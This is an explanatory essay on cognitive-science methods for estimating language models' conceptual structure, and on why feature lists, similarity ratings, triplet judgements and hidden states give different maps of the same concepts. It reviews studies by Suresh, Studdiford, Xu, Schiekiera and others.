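# Why language models give different estimates of the same concept in different tasks

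## How concepts are measured from answers

To find out what a language model knows about a concept, researchers mostly ask it questions and infer its knowledge from the answers, as psychologists have long done with people. Different questions can lead to different conclusions. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to list the features of reptiles and tools. Its list for an alligator included a tail, tough skin and the ability to stay underwater, which would place the alligator near other reptiles and far from a shovel. But when GPT-3 rated how similar pairs of these items were, its ratings implied an arrangement that fitted its feature lists poorly.

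The team asked FLAN-T5 XXL, a Google model, whether a shovel is more similar in meaning to an alligator or to a spanner, and it chose the alligator. But *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), by much the same group, tested models on whether a given property is true of a given thing, and of the openly available models tested, FLAN-T5 XXL matched people's judgments best. Both are elicitation tasks, which are tasks whose results are used to infer what a model knows.

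### From a prompt to an answer

The text that a model receives is its prompt. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For every token position the model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and revises it layer by layer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the revision at layer $\ell$ as a sum:

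$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward term works on one position at a time. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of the word "bank", which starts with the same numbers whether the sentence is about a river or a deposit but ends with very different ones.

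A model has no single hidden state for "alligator". In GPT-style models, the hidden state at each word can depend only on the text up to that word. If the prompt is "List the features of an alligator", the hidden state at the last word can reflect the instruction to list. If the prompt names the alligator before asking the question, the hidden state at that word can't depend on the question, so any difference between tasks must arise at later positions.

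The answer comes from the hidden state at the final position. The model compares it with a learned list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary and gives each token a score $z_i$. A formula called the softmax then turns scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with four candidate tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. When the temperature setting, $T$, is 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the most likely token's probability to 0.869, and raising the temperature to 2 reduces that probability to 0.453. A routine called the decoder then either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the computation repeats for the next token until the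 answer is complete.

A written answer contains less information than the computation that produced it. If the decoder always picks the most likely token, the answer is the same whether that token had a probability of 51% or 99%. If the decoder samples at random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. Suresh and colleagues ran their feature-listing prompt on GPT-3 at a temperature of 0.7, so they repeated it five times for each concept and pooled the results.

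### Three tasks and four words

Take four things from that study: a snake, a lizard, a hammer and a saw. In feature listing, the model (or person) names properties of each. Among the features GPT-3 produced were these:

- snake: have long body, can be dangerous to humans, are carnivorous
- lizard: have legs, can climb, are carnivores
- hammer: have handle, can be used for pounding nails, are a tool
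- saw: have handle, can be used to cut lumber, are a tool

The feature lists can be put in a table with a row for each thing and a column for each feature, with 1 where the thing's list includes the feature and 0 where it doesn't. The usual measure of distance between two rows is the cosine distance, which for ones and zeros is 1 minus the number of shared features divided by $\sqrt{n_a n_b}$, where $n_a$ and $n_b$ count the features each thing has. The hammer and the saw share two of their three features, so their distance is 0.33. The snake and the lizard share one, so theirs is 0.67, but only if someone decides that "are carnivorous" and "are carnivores" are the same feature. Otherwise they share none, and their distance is 1, the same as between the snake and the hammer.

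Lists also leave out most of what the lister knows. People mention a long neck when asked about giraffes and swans, but hardly anyone mentions it for anything else. Yet most people agree when asked directly that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello also have long necks, as Suresh and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper. A second step, called feature verification, therefore collects a yes or no answer for every pairing of a thing with a feature. Suppose the model says that snakes can climb, that lizards have long bodies and that saws can be dangerous to humans, but adds nothing else to the lists. The reptiles are now the closer pair, at a distance of 0.25, compared with 0.42 for the tools. The snake is also slightly closer to the saw than before.

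On real data, verification adds many features. In the 2025 study, people's lists gave about 20 features per concept, and the figure rose to about 700 after two models had checked some 6.4 million pairings. The added features carry useful information. In a test of 1,424 comparisons on which the tables before and after verification disagreed, the majority of 31 human judges sided with the verified table 86% of the time. However, FLAN-T5 tended to answer "true" to many questions, and a model that answers "true" too often makes different concepts look alike.

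Pairwise rating is more direct. The model rates each pair, typically from 1 for "extremely dissimilar" to 7 for "extremely similar", and subtracting the rating from 7 gives a simple measure of distance. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of things, so 30 concepts need 435 ratings, and the 1,854 object concepts in THINGS, a widely used collection, would need more than 1.7 million. Raters also use number scales differently, and *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives this as the reason designs with three words emerged as an alternative.

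In a triplet judgement, the model chooses which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. Is a snake more like a lizard or a hammer? No scale comes into it. With four things there are twelve such questions, and eight of them set a thing of the same kind against a thing of the other kind. The other four are awkward: a hammer has to be more like either a snake or a lizard. In a set of fifteen reptiles and fifteen tools, about a quarter of all possible questions are like this. One that Suresh and colleagues print asks whether an anvil is more similar to a caiman or a tortoise. GPT-3 picked the caiman and FLAN-T5 XXL the tortoise, and it's hard to see what either choice reveals about anvils. (Some researchers ask for the odd one out of three words instead. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language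 Models*, treat the two versions as equivalent and found that they yield comparable structures.)

With invented ratings of 6 for the reptiles, 5 for the tools and 1 for every mixed pair, the distances for the four things are:

| Pair | Listing only | Listing and verification | Rating (7 minus the number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| snake, lizard | 0.67 | 0.25 | 1 |
| hammer, saw | 0.33 | 0.42 | 2 |
| snake, saw | 1 | 0.75 | 6 |
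| snake, hammer | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| lizard, hammer | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| lizard, saw | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Each column is an estimate of conceptual structure, the pattern of similarities and differences among a set of concepts. The units differ between columns, so only the patterns can be compared. Triplet judgements have no column because they are statements such as "the snake is closer to the lizard than to the hammer", and we can get distances from them only by fitting a map to them.

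### From a table to a map

A map gives each concept a point, placed so that the distances between points match the table as well as possible. The standard method for making a map from a table of distances is multidimensional scaling. How many dimensions the map needs depends on the table. In the "listing only" column, all four mixed distances, each between a reptile and a tool, are 1. On a flat map, only two points are at a distance of 1 from both the snake and the lizard, one on each side of the line between them. The hammer and the saw would have to share one of these points or sit almost 1.9 apart, but their distance in the table is 0.33. A three-dimensional map can match all the distances, because the line between the tools can run crosswise to the line between the reptiles. Placing thirty concepts in three dimensions, as Suresh and colleagues did, usually distorts some distances.

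For triplet judgements the fitting works from choices. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, state the rule. If $D_{ij}$ is the squared distance between points $i$ and $j$, the probability of judging $i$ closer to $j$ than to $k$ is

$$f(D_{ik} - D_{ij}), \qquad f(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $f$ rises with the difference. Equal distances mean a coin toss, and a large gap makes the choice nearly certain. A computer shifts the points until the map predicts the recorded choices well, and the researchers check it on choices they held back. The method doesn't need every possible question. In their work on 77 models, Studdiford and colleagues calculated that a 30-dimensional map of 128 concepts called for at least 26,900 judgements, and they collected 35,000 from each model.

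Maps like these can recover structure that nobody put into the questions. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models rated the similarity of musical tones. The ratings fell as the tones moved apart in pitch but rose again at the octave, so the best map was a helix, as it is for people. The paper also cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's objection that human similarity judgements break the rules that distances obey. For example, a distance is the same in both directions, so a map imposes a symmetry that the answers may not have.

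### What one task cannot separate

FLAN-T5 XXL may have answered "alligator" to the shovel question because it represents shovels and alligators as similar. Or it may represent both sensibly but make an error when choosing a one-word answer, such as confusing which word is the reference or favouring whichever option comes first. The recorded answer would be the same either way. The answering step can fail by itself, as it did when a related model, FLAN-UL2, replied "Dangerous" when asked whether a caiman or a crocodile is more similar to a shovel.

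Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, made the general point about people. Psychologists were then arguing over whether the mind stores visual images as something like pictures or as abstract propositions. Anderson argued that nobody can evaluate a claim about a representation without also specifying the processes that operate on it, because very different representations, each with suitable processes, can predict identical behaviour. Not everyone accepted this. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support so sweeping a conclusion, and listed "behavioral data cannot distinguish alternative models" among its fallacies. The problem with a single task is more modest and survives that reply. An answer depends on what the model represents and on how the task uses it, and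 one answer can't say how much each contributed. (Anderson allowed that decisive physiological data might settle matters. In a language model the nearest equivalent is the hidden states, which researchers can read directly if they have the model itself.)

The second study by Studdiford and colleagues shows how the results depend on the task. They used 46 roughly round objects, some fruit and vegetables and the rest artefacts, with sizes balanced across the two groups. When asked only which of two objects was most similar to a third, the models mostly chose by kind. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, kind strongly predicted the choices and size had no detectable effect. An instruction to compare by size did bring out size judgements, so someone who had only the first answers might wrongly conclude that the model has no information about how big an orange is. The maps from the size judgements still matched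 people's badly.

Psychologists' standard remedy is to measure the same thing in more than one way and see whether the results agree. The classic statement of this approach, Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), treats every test as a union of a trait with a method, so that part of any score comes from the method. In one of its examples, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of each other's honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. Two different traits measured in the same way agreed far better than one trait measured in two ways. Some of this gap was due to the word-association test's low reliability (0.28), but that alone would have allowed a correlation of up to about 0.48. A researcher who had only the classmates' ratings would have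 seen nothing wrong. When methods with different quirks agree, the agreement is less likely to come from the quirks and more likely to come from the trait being measured.

Campbell and Fiske used "reliability" for agreement between methods that are as alike as possible and "validity" for agreement between methods that are as different as possible, and they treated the two as regions on a continuum. For language models, a change of wording falls at the reliability end. Suresh and colleagues word their listing prompt as "List the features of", "List all the properties of" and "List all features of", which all set the same task. Their verification prompt also set the same task when it called for "Yes/No" in 2023 and "True or False" in 2025. Going from listing to rating, or from rating to triplet judgement, changes the task, because the model has to do something different with the same knowledge.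 The number of words changed is a poor guide to whether the task has changed. The size prompt in the round-objects study only adds "in terms of SIZE" to the neutral one, but it sets a different task because the model has to make a different comparison.

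## One model, thirty concepts and three tasks

In 2023 Suresh and colleagues had GPT-3 list features of thirty things, judge triplets of them and rate them in pairs. They made a map of the thirty things from each set of answers and compared the maps, then did the same with people's answers. People's maps agreed well with one another, and GPT-3's agreed less well. A first version of the study, *Behavioral estimates of conceptual structure are robust across tasks in humans* (Suresh, Padua and colleagues, 2023), had only the lists and the triplets. The models are now several generations old, so the numbers can't be assumed to describe current ones. The design is still worth examining because it is simple enough to show where such a comparison can go wrong.

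### The concepts and the people

Fifteen of the concepts are tools: axe, saw, knife, chisel, hammer, nail, anvil, screwdriver, spanner, shovel, paintbrush, oilcan, grinding disc, lawn mower and vacuum cleaner. The other fifteen are reptiles and amphibians: turtle, tortoise, alligator, crocodile, caiman, lizard, gecko, chameleon, blindworm, snake, cobra, "boa python", toad, salamander and dinosaur. The team wanted one group of living things and one of non-living things, each with some internal structure, such as the snakes, lizards and crocodilians among the reptiles.

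Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium had already collected the human feature lists by asking 1,003 people, in Dutch, to write down ten features for each of six to ten words. The lists covered 295 concepts. Four raters had then judged whether each feature was true of each concept. Suresh and colleagues counted a feature as true of a concept if at least one rater had accepted it, calculated cosine distances from the resulting table, and used multidimensional scaling to make a three-dimensional map.

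For the triplets, the researchers recruited 18 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each answered 200 questions chosen at random from 12,180 possible ones, which gave 3,600 answers. The map fitted to 90% of the answers correctly predicted 75% of the rest, about the rate at which people agreed with one another. For the pairwise ratings, ten people scored similarity from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged their scores.

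### What GPT-3 had to do

The researchers edited GPT-3's pooled lists before putting them into a table. They split "has a long neck" into "has neck" and "has long neck", for example, and treated different wordings of the same property as one feature, but they didn't merge synonyms. They also kept GPT-3's mistakes, such as an anvil having wings. In the first version of the study, the edited lists produced 580 features and a table of 17,400 cells, of which only 786 contained a 1. GPT-3 then answered a yes-or-no question about every cell, which raised the number of 1s to 7,845 and the average number of features per concept from 26 to about 260.

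Of the three tasks, the triplet task had the most similar conditions for GPT-3 and people. The researchers gave GPT-3 exactly the questions that the people had answered, and fitted its map with the same algorithm and settings. The map predicted 78% of the answers they had held back.

The rating task was matched less closely between people and GPT-3. People simply rated how similar one thing was to another on a scale of 1 to 7, while GPT-3's prompt also gave every number a label. These labels mix how similar two things are with how sure the rater is. A 2 means "very dissimilar", but a 3 means "likely dissimilar" and a 5 means "likely similar". No number clearly fits the judgment that a hammer and a paintbrush are definitely but only slightly similar.

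The team also tested two Google models, FLAN-T5 XXL and FLAN-UL2.

### How to compare two maps

Two maps of the same things can look different for reasons that don't matter. One may be upside down, or twice as large. The comparison therefore begins by shifting, rotating (or reflecting) and rescaling one map until its points lie as close as possible to the matching points on the other. What remains is real disagreement. The squared Procrustes correlation expresses it as a share:

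$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared distances left after fitting}}{\text{sum of squared distances of the target's points from their centre}}$$

A value of 1 means the maps have the same shape. Studdiford and colleagues, who use the same measure in their work on round objects, call it "maximally generous" because the fitting removes every difference it can. Even two unrelated maps score a little above zero, because the fitting uses whichever rotation aligns them best.

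A map with one dimension is just a line, and there the measure reduces to the ordinary squared correlation, $r^2$. Suppose three things lie at 0, 1 and 5 on one line and at 0, 3 and 5 on another. Shifting each set so that its mean is zero gives −2, −1 and 3 for the first and −2.67, 0.33 and 2.33 for the second. Multiplying the first set by 0.86 brings it as close as possible to the second. The errors that remain are 0.95, 1.19 and 0.24, and their squares add up to 2.38. The squares of the second set add up to 12.67, so

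$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{2.38}{12.67} = 0.81$$

Two maps can share a broad layout and score as high as 0.81, but still disagree about which things are closest to each other. On the first line, the middle thing is nearer to the thing at 0, and on the second it is nearer to the thing at 5. Someone using the first map and someone using the second would give opposite answers if asked which of those two things the middle one is more similar to.

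### What the maps showed

The three comparisons between human maps gave 0.96, 0.84 and 0.72. Each of GPT-3's maps accounted for the following percentages of the variance in people's maps:

| GPT-3's map from | People's feature lists | People's triplet judgements | People's pairwise ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists (verified) | 89 | 78 | 89 |
| Triplet judgements | 82 | 80 | 69 |
| Pairwise ratings | 32 | 14 | 51 |

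The first two rows are similar to the human results. Five of the six values are higher than 72%, the lowest figure for two human maps. GPT-3's lists matched people's ratings better than some of the human tasks matched each other. These two rows alone would suggest that GPT-3's concepts are human-like.

The bottom row is the outlier. GPT-3's ratings fitted people's ratings best and fitted the human maps from other tasks much less well. Campbell and Fiske would have attributed this pattern to the method, since rating may affect people's and models' maps in partly the same way.

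GPT-3's ratings also matched its other answers poorly, accounting for less than half of the variance in each of its list and triplet maps. Its lists and triplets agreed better with each other. The 72% in the paper's conclusion is apparently for this pair, and the table gives an independent reason to think the figure can't be very low. Before squaring, a Procrustes correlation behaves like the cosine of an angle between two maps, and that angle can't be larger than the sum of the two maps' angles to a third. GPT-3's list map is about 19° from people's list map, since the squared cosine of 19° is roughly 0.89. Its triplet map is about 25° from people's list map. GPT-3's two maps are therefore at most about 44° apart, so their squared correlation is roughly 0.5 or higher.

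People and GPT-3 still differ when the ratings are left out. In the first version of the study, agreement between human lists and human triplets was 0.90, even though the two came from different people, in different languages, years apart. GPT-3's 0.72 (if that is the right reading of the figure) is clearly lower. But the gap is much smaller than the published paper's title suggests by contrasting human concepts that cohere with model concepts that don't.

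The published paper is also inconsistent about the triplets. Its conclusion describes GPT-3's triplet map as a poor match for people's, although the paper's results give 82%, 80% and 69%. The conclusion probably kept much of its wording from the first version, in which Suresh and colleagues had found that the triplet map accounted for less than half of the variance in the human maps, and less than half in GPT-3's own list map.

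With the same thirty concepts, the match between GPT-3's triplets and people's lists rose from under 50% to 82% between versions of the study. That change is larger than any difference between GPT-3's lists and its triplets in the final table. The exact model used may explain it, because "GPT-3" was a family of models, and the published appendix prints answers from two of them, davinci-002 and davinci-003. The two gave the same answers to the five sample questions there, so the samples don't settle whether the model was the cause. A comparison between tasks is hard to interpret if the result for one task can change this much between versions of the same study.

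In the first version, GPT-3's unverified lists matched people's maps less well than its verified lists did, although the same model had produced both. The verified lists accounted for 66% of the variance in a map made from GPT-3's internal word representations, and 61% in a map made from word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it.

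### The FLAN models and written-out reasoning

Suresh and colleagues generally found that estimates from each model they tested agreed less well across tasks than people's did. The FLAN models may not have been able to do the triplet task at all. Two of the five sample questions have an obvious answer. A shovel is more like a spanner than an alligator, and a paintbrush is more like a chisel than a toad. Both GPT-3 models got both right. FLAN-T5 XXL got the paintbrush right but chose the alligator for the shovel. FLAN-UL2 got both wrong.

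These five examples show that a map made from FLAN-UL2's choices would contain many answers that no sensible theory of its concepts should have to explain, though five is far too few to estimate an error rate. FLAN-T5 XXL later succeeded at verifying features, so the triplet format is at least as likely as confusion about tools to have caused its poor choices.

The team also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This brought the maps closer to people's for the models they tried it on. Agreement between a model's own maps rose for only some of those models, and it stayed well below the human level. So a model can become more human-like on each task without becoming much more consistent across tasks. This is the part of the study most relevant to current models, many of which reason at length before answering, but it is weak evidence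 of how they would perform.

### An easy set of concepts

Reptiles and tools are very easy to tell apart, and separating them greatly raises a map's score on the measure. A map that puts all fifteen reptiles at one point and all fifteen tools at another contains no information except the category. Its squared Procrustes correlation with any other map of the same thirty things equals the share of that other map's variance that lies between the two categories.

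Suppose the centres of the two groups on a human map are 4 units apart, and each thing lies 1 unit from the centre of its group. Each group's centre is 2 units from the middle of the whole map, so the average squared distance of a thing from the middle is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. The category accounts for 4 of that 5, so the map with only two points scores 0.80.

GPT-3's triplet map scored 0.80 against people's triplet map. According to the first version of the study, the human maps strongly separated living from non-living things and showed comparatively little structure within each group. Most of GPT-3's score could therefore have come from matching that separation, though its map may also have captured some of the structure within the groups.

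The triplet answers point the same way. For any given reference word there are 406 possible pairs of options. In 210 of them, or 52%, one option belongs to the same category as the reference and the other doesn't. In the remaining 48%, both options come from the same category, so knowing the category is no help. Someone who always answered the first kind correctly and tossed a coin for the second would agree with another such person on about 76% of questions:

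$$0.52 + \frac{0.48}{2} = 0.76$$

A map containing only the two categories would predict that person's answers equally well. The actual success rates were 75% for people and 78% for GPT-3. Both groups of answers may have contained finer distinctions, offset by occasional slips on the easy questions, but the success rates alone don't show them. The study's set-up is good at detecting whether a model can tell a reptile from a tool, but much weaker at detecting whether it treats a caiman as closer to a crocodile than to a gecko.

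This makes the low scores more informative than the high ones. If two maps each have 80% of their variance between the categories, the same reasoning about angles shows that they must agree at 0.36 or better, however much they differ within the categories. GPT-3's ratings scored 0.32 against people's lists and 0.14 against people's triplets. If the human maps resembled the example, GPT-3's ratings must have blurred the difference between reptiles and tools. Yet the same model kept the two groups apart in its lists and its triplet choices, so it probably had the distinction but failed to express it in its ratings.

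Using three dimensions probably adds to the problem. One dimension can separate the categories, which leaves two to distinguish the thirty concepts from their neighbours. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set of concepts might reveal a different degree of agreement across tasks. The difference could go either way, because more categories would give a model's estimates more ways to vary between tasks, but people would also find finer maps harder to reproduce from one task to another.

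### Why the ratings may have failed

There are several possible explanations, and the study can't separate them. One is the odd labels on the scale. Another is that a single whole number is a coarse answer. With 435 pairs and only seven possible ratings, many pairs must tie, and a model that tends to give the same two or three ratings will lose most of the differences between pairs.

Averaging also made the human ratings more reliable. If ten raters make independent errors, taking their mean reduces the variance of the error to a tenth. The team mentions no repeated ratings by GPT-3, so its map may well rest on one number per pair, with no other ratings to offset a bad answer. Estimating how much unreliable answers alone could have lowered the agreement would require repeated ratings. The objection to rating scales in *Cat, Rat, Meow* doesn't apply, though, because GPT-3 was a single rater.

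GPT-3 did worst on the task where the comparison with people was least even. On the triplets, where GPT-3 and people answered the same questions and their answers went through the same fitting, GPT-3 looked fairly human. The largest piece of evidence for inconsistency therefore comes from the weakest part of the design, though a better rating prompt might not have closed the gap.

The human figures have a limitation too. Belgian students made the lists and American workers judged the triplets, so no single person did all three tasks, whereas one model did. The study therefore shows that the averages of different groups of people agree across tasks. Averaging usually smooths out individual variation, so the averages can agree even when individuals are inconsistent. The suggestion that people have a stable conceptual "core" that models lack goes beyond this evidence.

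### Newer models

A search found no study that repeats the three tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. Two larger, similar studies each cover a different part of the question.

The first is the triplet study of 77 openly available models by Studdiford and colleagues, from the same laboratory. Their 128 objects include animals, food, clothing, furniture and vehicles, and their human map comes from 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people. They used 30 dimensions instead of three, and the scores were far lower. The squared Procrustes correlation with people ranged from 0.11 to 0.42 for a group of models that they examined at successive stages of training. This test was harder, because a broad split between two categories was no longer enough for a high score, so the lower scores don't show that these models understand objects less well than GPT-3, which scored 0.80. Studdiford and colleagues also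 measured the match inside single categories, and found it better for furniture and containers than for animals and food.

Two of their findings bear on what a triplet map measures. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models with much lower scores on standard tests of ability, so general ability doesn't guarantee a human-like map. The best predictor of a good match was instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 before that training, 0.30 after its first stage and 0.42 after its last. Instruction tuning may change how a model organises concepts such as lions and banjos, but it also changes how the model answers a question with two options. A higher score could reflect either change, and the study can't separate them because it used only one task.

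The second study does compare two tasks, though not the same ones. For *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17.5 million answers from eight open models about 5,000 common nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model received a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Over 313 rounds, each noun appeared with every other noun. In the free-association task, the model received the noun alone and produced five words, 126 times per noun. Each task thus yielded a little over 600 associations per noun.

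The researchers then compared each task's table of similarities with one calculated from the model's hidden states. The average correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. The model, the nouns and the number of answers were the same or nearly the same, so the task is the most likely cause of the difference. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute it to how the answers fill the table. In free association, the model can choose from its whole vocabulary, so two related nouns may share few responses even when the model treats them as similar. In forced choice, the model picks from the same set of candidates for every noun, so the rows overlap much more.

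GPT-3's feature lists had the same problem before verification, when fewer than 5% of the cells contained a 1. Asking the same model about every cell produced a fuller table and a map closer to people's. In both studies, part of the disagreement between tasks comes from how much each task reveals to the researcher.

The newer study also gives a reason to be careful about generalizing from reptiles and tools. Forced choice agreed with hidden states better than free association did, by about 0.13 for nouns naming plants, animals and food, and by about 0.30 for nouns for thoughts, attributes and feelings. These figures don't measure agreement between the two tasks. Still, if the choice of task matters more for abstract words, thirty concrete concepts would be a poor guide to how consistent a model's estimates are for concepts like justice or regret.

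## Other ways of measuring a model's concepts

GPT-3's ratings and feature lists implied different arrangements of the same thirty things. The model may still have had a more stable internal arrangement that some tasks revealed better than others. Researchers have looked for such an arrangement in the hidden states of models whose internals are open, and in answers to questions that each require very little of the model.

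### Naming a concept from its description

A reverse dictionary gives the word that matches a definition. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this task to measure a model's concepts. The prompt gives examples, each consisting of a description, an arrow and the right word, and ends with a new description and an arrow. The model then has to supply the word, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Starting from a description avoids the ambiguity of words like "bat".

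The team treated the hidden state at the final arrow, one layer before the last, as the model's representation of the concept. They collected it for about 1,480 of the objects in THINGS, mainly from Meta's Llama 3 70B, in a version trained only to predict text. They calculated how similar each pair of concepts was, which gave a table of similarities, and repeated the procedure with different examples in the prompt. The correlation between two such tables shows how far two contexts agree about which concepts are alike. (The usual name for this comparison is representational similarity analysis.)

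The table from one example in the prompt correlated at 0.80 with the table from 120 examples, and the correlation rose to 0.97 with 24 examples. Over the same range, the share of concepts the model named correctly rose from 80% to 89%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model has a "context-independent" structure.

Only the examples changed between contexts here. The model always read a description and named the thing, so the comparison is near the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum. The three-task study changed what the model had to do, and it compared written answers instead of hidden states. Both results can be true, because a model could have a steady arrangement of concepts in its hidden states at the arrow and still produce ratings that fit it badly. Xu and colleagues caution that models "do not necessarily draw on these representations during typical text generation".

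Some of the stability may also arise because a hidden state so close to the output mainly has to determine the next word. If the model is about to write "moon" after either set of examples, the two hidden states should be similar for that reason alone. As this explanation predicts, accuracy and the stability of the table rose together as the number of examples grew (rank correlation 0.976).

It is probably not the whole explanation, though. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, traced a similar structure back to about the middle of Llama 3.1 70B's 80 layers. They isolated the part of the hidden state that the middle and late layers share, and its pattern of similarities also became steadier with more examples. They then ablated this part, meaning they removed it to see what changed. At the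 most sensitive layers, the correct word's probability typically fell to less than 37% of its former value. When they kept only this part, the model performed almost normally until the final layers.

The model therefore uses this structure to name things, but it must also have other ways of naming them, because removing the structure didn't stop it completely. Tests with antonyms, capital cities, landmarks and national parks gave comparable results, but the contexts in those tests also differed only in their examples. Neither study tests whether a model uses the same structure when it lists features or rates pairs.

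The 2025 study compared the structure with several kinds of human judgement. Similarities between hidden states correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, against 0.46 for FastText, an older method similar to word2vec. The hidden states also predicted which of three objects people would choose as the odd one out 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and disagreement among people limits any method to about 68%. People had judged pictures in that task, and the predictions were worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. For ratings such as how fast or how large an animal is, the team changed the prompt and collected new hidden states. The median correlation with people's ratings was then 0.82, but because the hidden states were collected with a different prompt, this doesn't show that one fixed structure can answer every question.

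### Choices from the layers and choices from the prompt

The review *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) lists choices that can materially change the similarities computed from hidden states, including the layer, how the software splits words into tokens and how researchers define a category. When Schiekiera and colleagues averaged each noun's hidden states over 50 ordinary sentences, the similarities correlated at 0.35 with the model's forced choices. When they took the hidden states from a prompt about the word, the correlation was 0.43 to 0.46. The layers that agreed best with the forced choices were about 72% of the way through the model with the sentences and about 30% with the prompt.

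In the same study, a model's hidden-state similarities correlated at 0.74 with the average of the other seven models' hidden-state similarities, but at only 0.43 with its own forced choices. This supports the idea that language models come to arrange concepts in broadly similar ways, and it suggests that their answers reveal only part of how they do so.

*Cat, Rat, Meow* compares models' hidden states with their answers on the same set of triplet judgements. The researchers used 2,539 triplets for which at least 17 people had chosen which of two words was closer to a reference word. To get a choice from a layer, they gave the model each word by itself, recorded the layer's hidden state, and took the option whose hidden state was more similar to the reference word's. They also prompted the models to choose. The table gives the share of choices that matched the human majority. The number before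 "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Choices from its best layer | Prompted choices |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82% | 83% |

The average person matched the majority 82% of the time. Choices based on the smallest models' layers come close to that, but their prompted choices are no better than a coin toss. Invalid answers explain little of the gap, since they were only 4% of the smallest Qwen model's answers and 1% of the smallest Llama's. The layers contained the information, but the models didn't use it when answering, which is one possible explanation for FLAN-T5 XXL's results with alligator and shovel.

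Picking the best layer after seeing the results slightly favours the layer method, but with this many triplets the bias should be far too small to matter for the smallest models. The layer method also presents each word alone, while the prompt presents all three together.

The equal scores of the larger models are harder to interpret, because the researchers compared both sets of choices with people's but not with each other. Llama 3.1 8B's layer and its prompted answers each differ from the majority on 18% of triplets. They could agree with each other on as few as 64% of triplets or on all of them, depending on how many of those differences fall on the same triplets. By contrast, Llama 3.2 1B's scores of 80% and 48% mean that its two sets of choices differ on at least 32% of triplets.

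Four models from Apple's OpenELM family scored zero when prompted because none of their answers had the required form, even though their best layers matched people on 77% to 81% of triplets. Most of the other models also scored around zero when they received only the question that people had answered, without instructions to reply in one word. These low scores result from the rules for accepting an answer, so they don't measure the models' concepts.

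Prompted answers can also match people better than the hidden states do. The researchers tested two small models that DeepSeek had trained to reason in writing before answering. In the larger one, the best layer matched people on 71% of triplets, while the prompted answers matched people on 80%. The researchers speculate that hidden states need to represent an answer less directly when a model can work it out over many steps. But both models started from versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics, and ordinary Qwen 2.5 models scored only 66% or 67% from their layers before instruction tuning. The low layer score may therefore be unrelated to reasoning.

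### Changing the basis of comparison

People and models disagree on the triplet that gives the paper its title. Asked whether "cat" is closer in meaning to "rat" or "meow", most people choose "meow", but the best layer of every model without instruction tuning places "cat" closer to "rat". Both answers are reasonable, because cats and rats are both animals and cats meow. Two estimates of a concept can therefore differ because they use different kinds of similarity, even if the knowledge behind them is the same.

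In their steering study, Studdiford and colleagues tested whether they could make three models judge similarity by either kind or size. They used 46 round objects, including an orange, which is like a lemon in kind but like a tennis ball in size. They tried both written instructions and methods that change the model's hidden states directly. One of the direct methods subtracts the average hidden state for one sort of prompt from the average for another, then adds the difference to the model's hidden states while it answers. Written instructions produced more correct judgements than any of the direct methods, for both kind and size.

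Correct judgements didn't guarantee a human-like map. These are the correlations between the models' maps and the map from people's size judgements, before squaring:

| Model | No basis given | Told to judge by size |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.57 | 0.34 |

The instruction brought only one of the three models closer to people, and the study doesn't establish why. Perhaps the models' remaining size errors followed patterns that people's errors don't. Or perhaps people can't ignore kind completely when they judge size. If so, a model that ignored it completely would give more correct answers but produce a map less like people's.

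A model with a good grasp of oranges should give the same map when two tasks require the same comparison, but not for every question, since people's maps also change with the instruction. Feature lists, ratings and triplets often don't specify the basis for comparison, and some of the disagreement between them may arise because the model uses a different basis in each.

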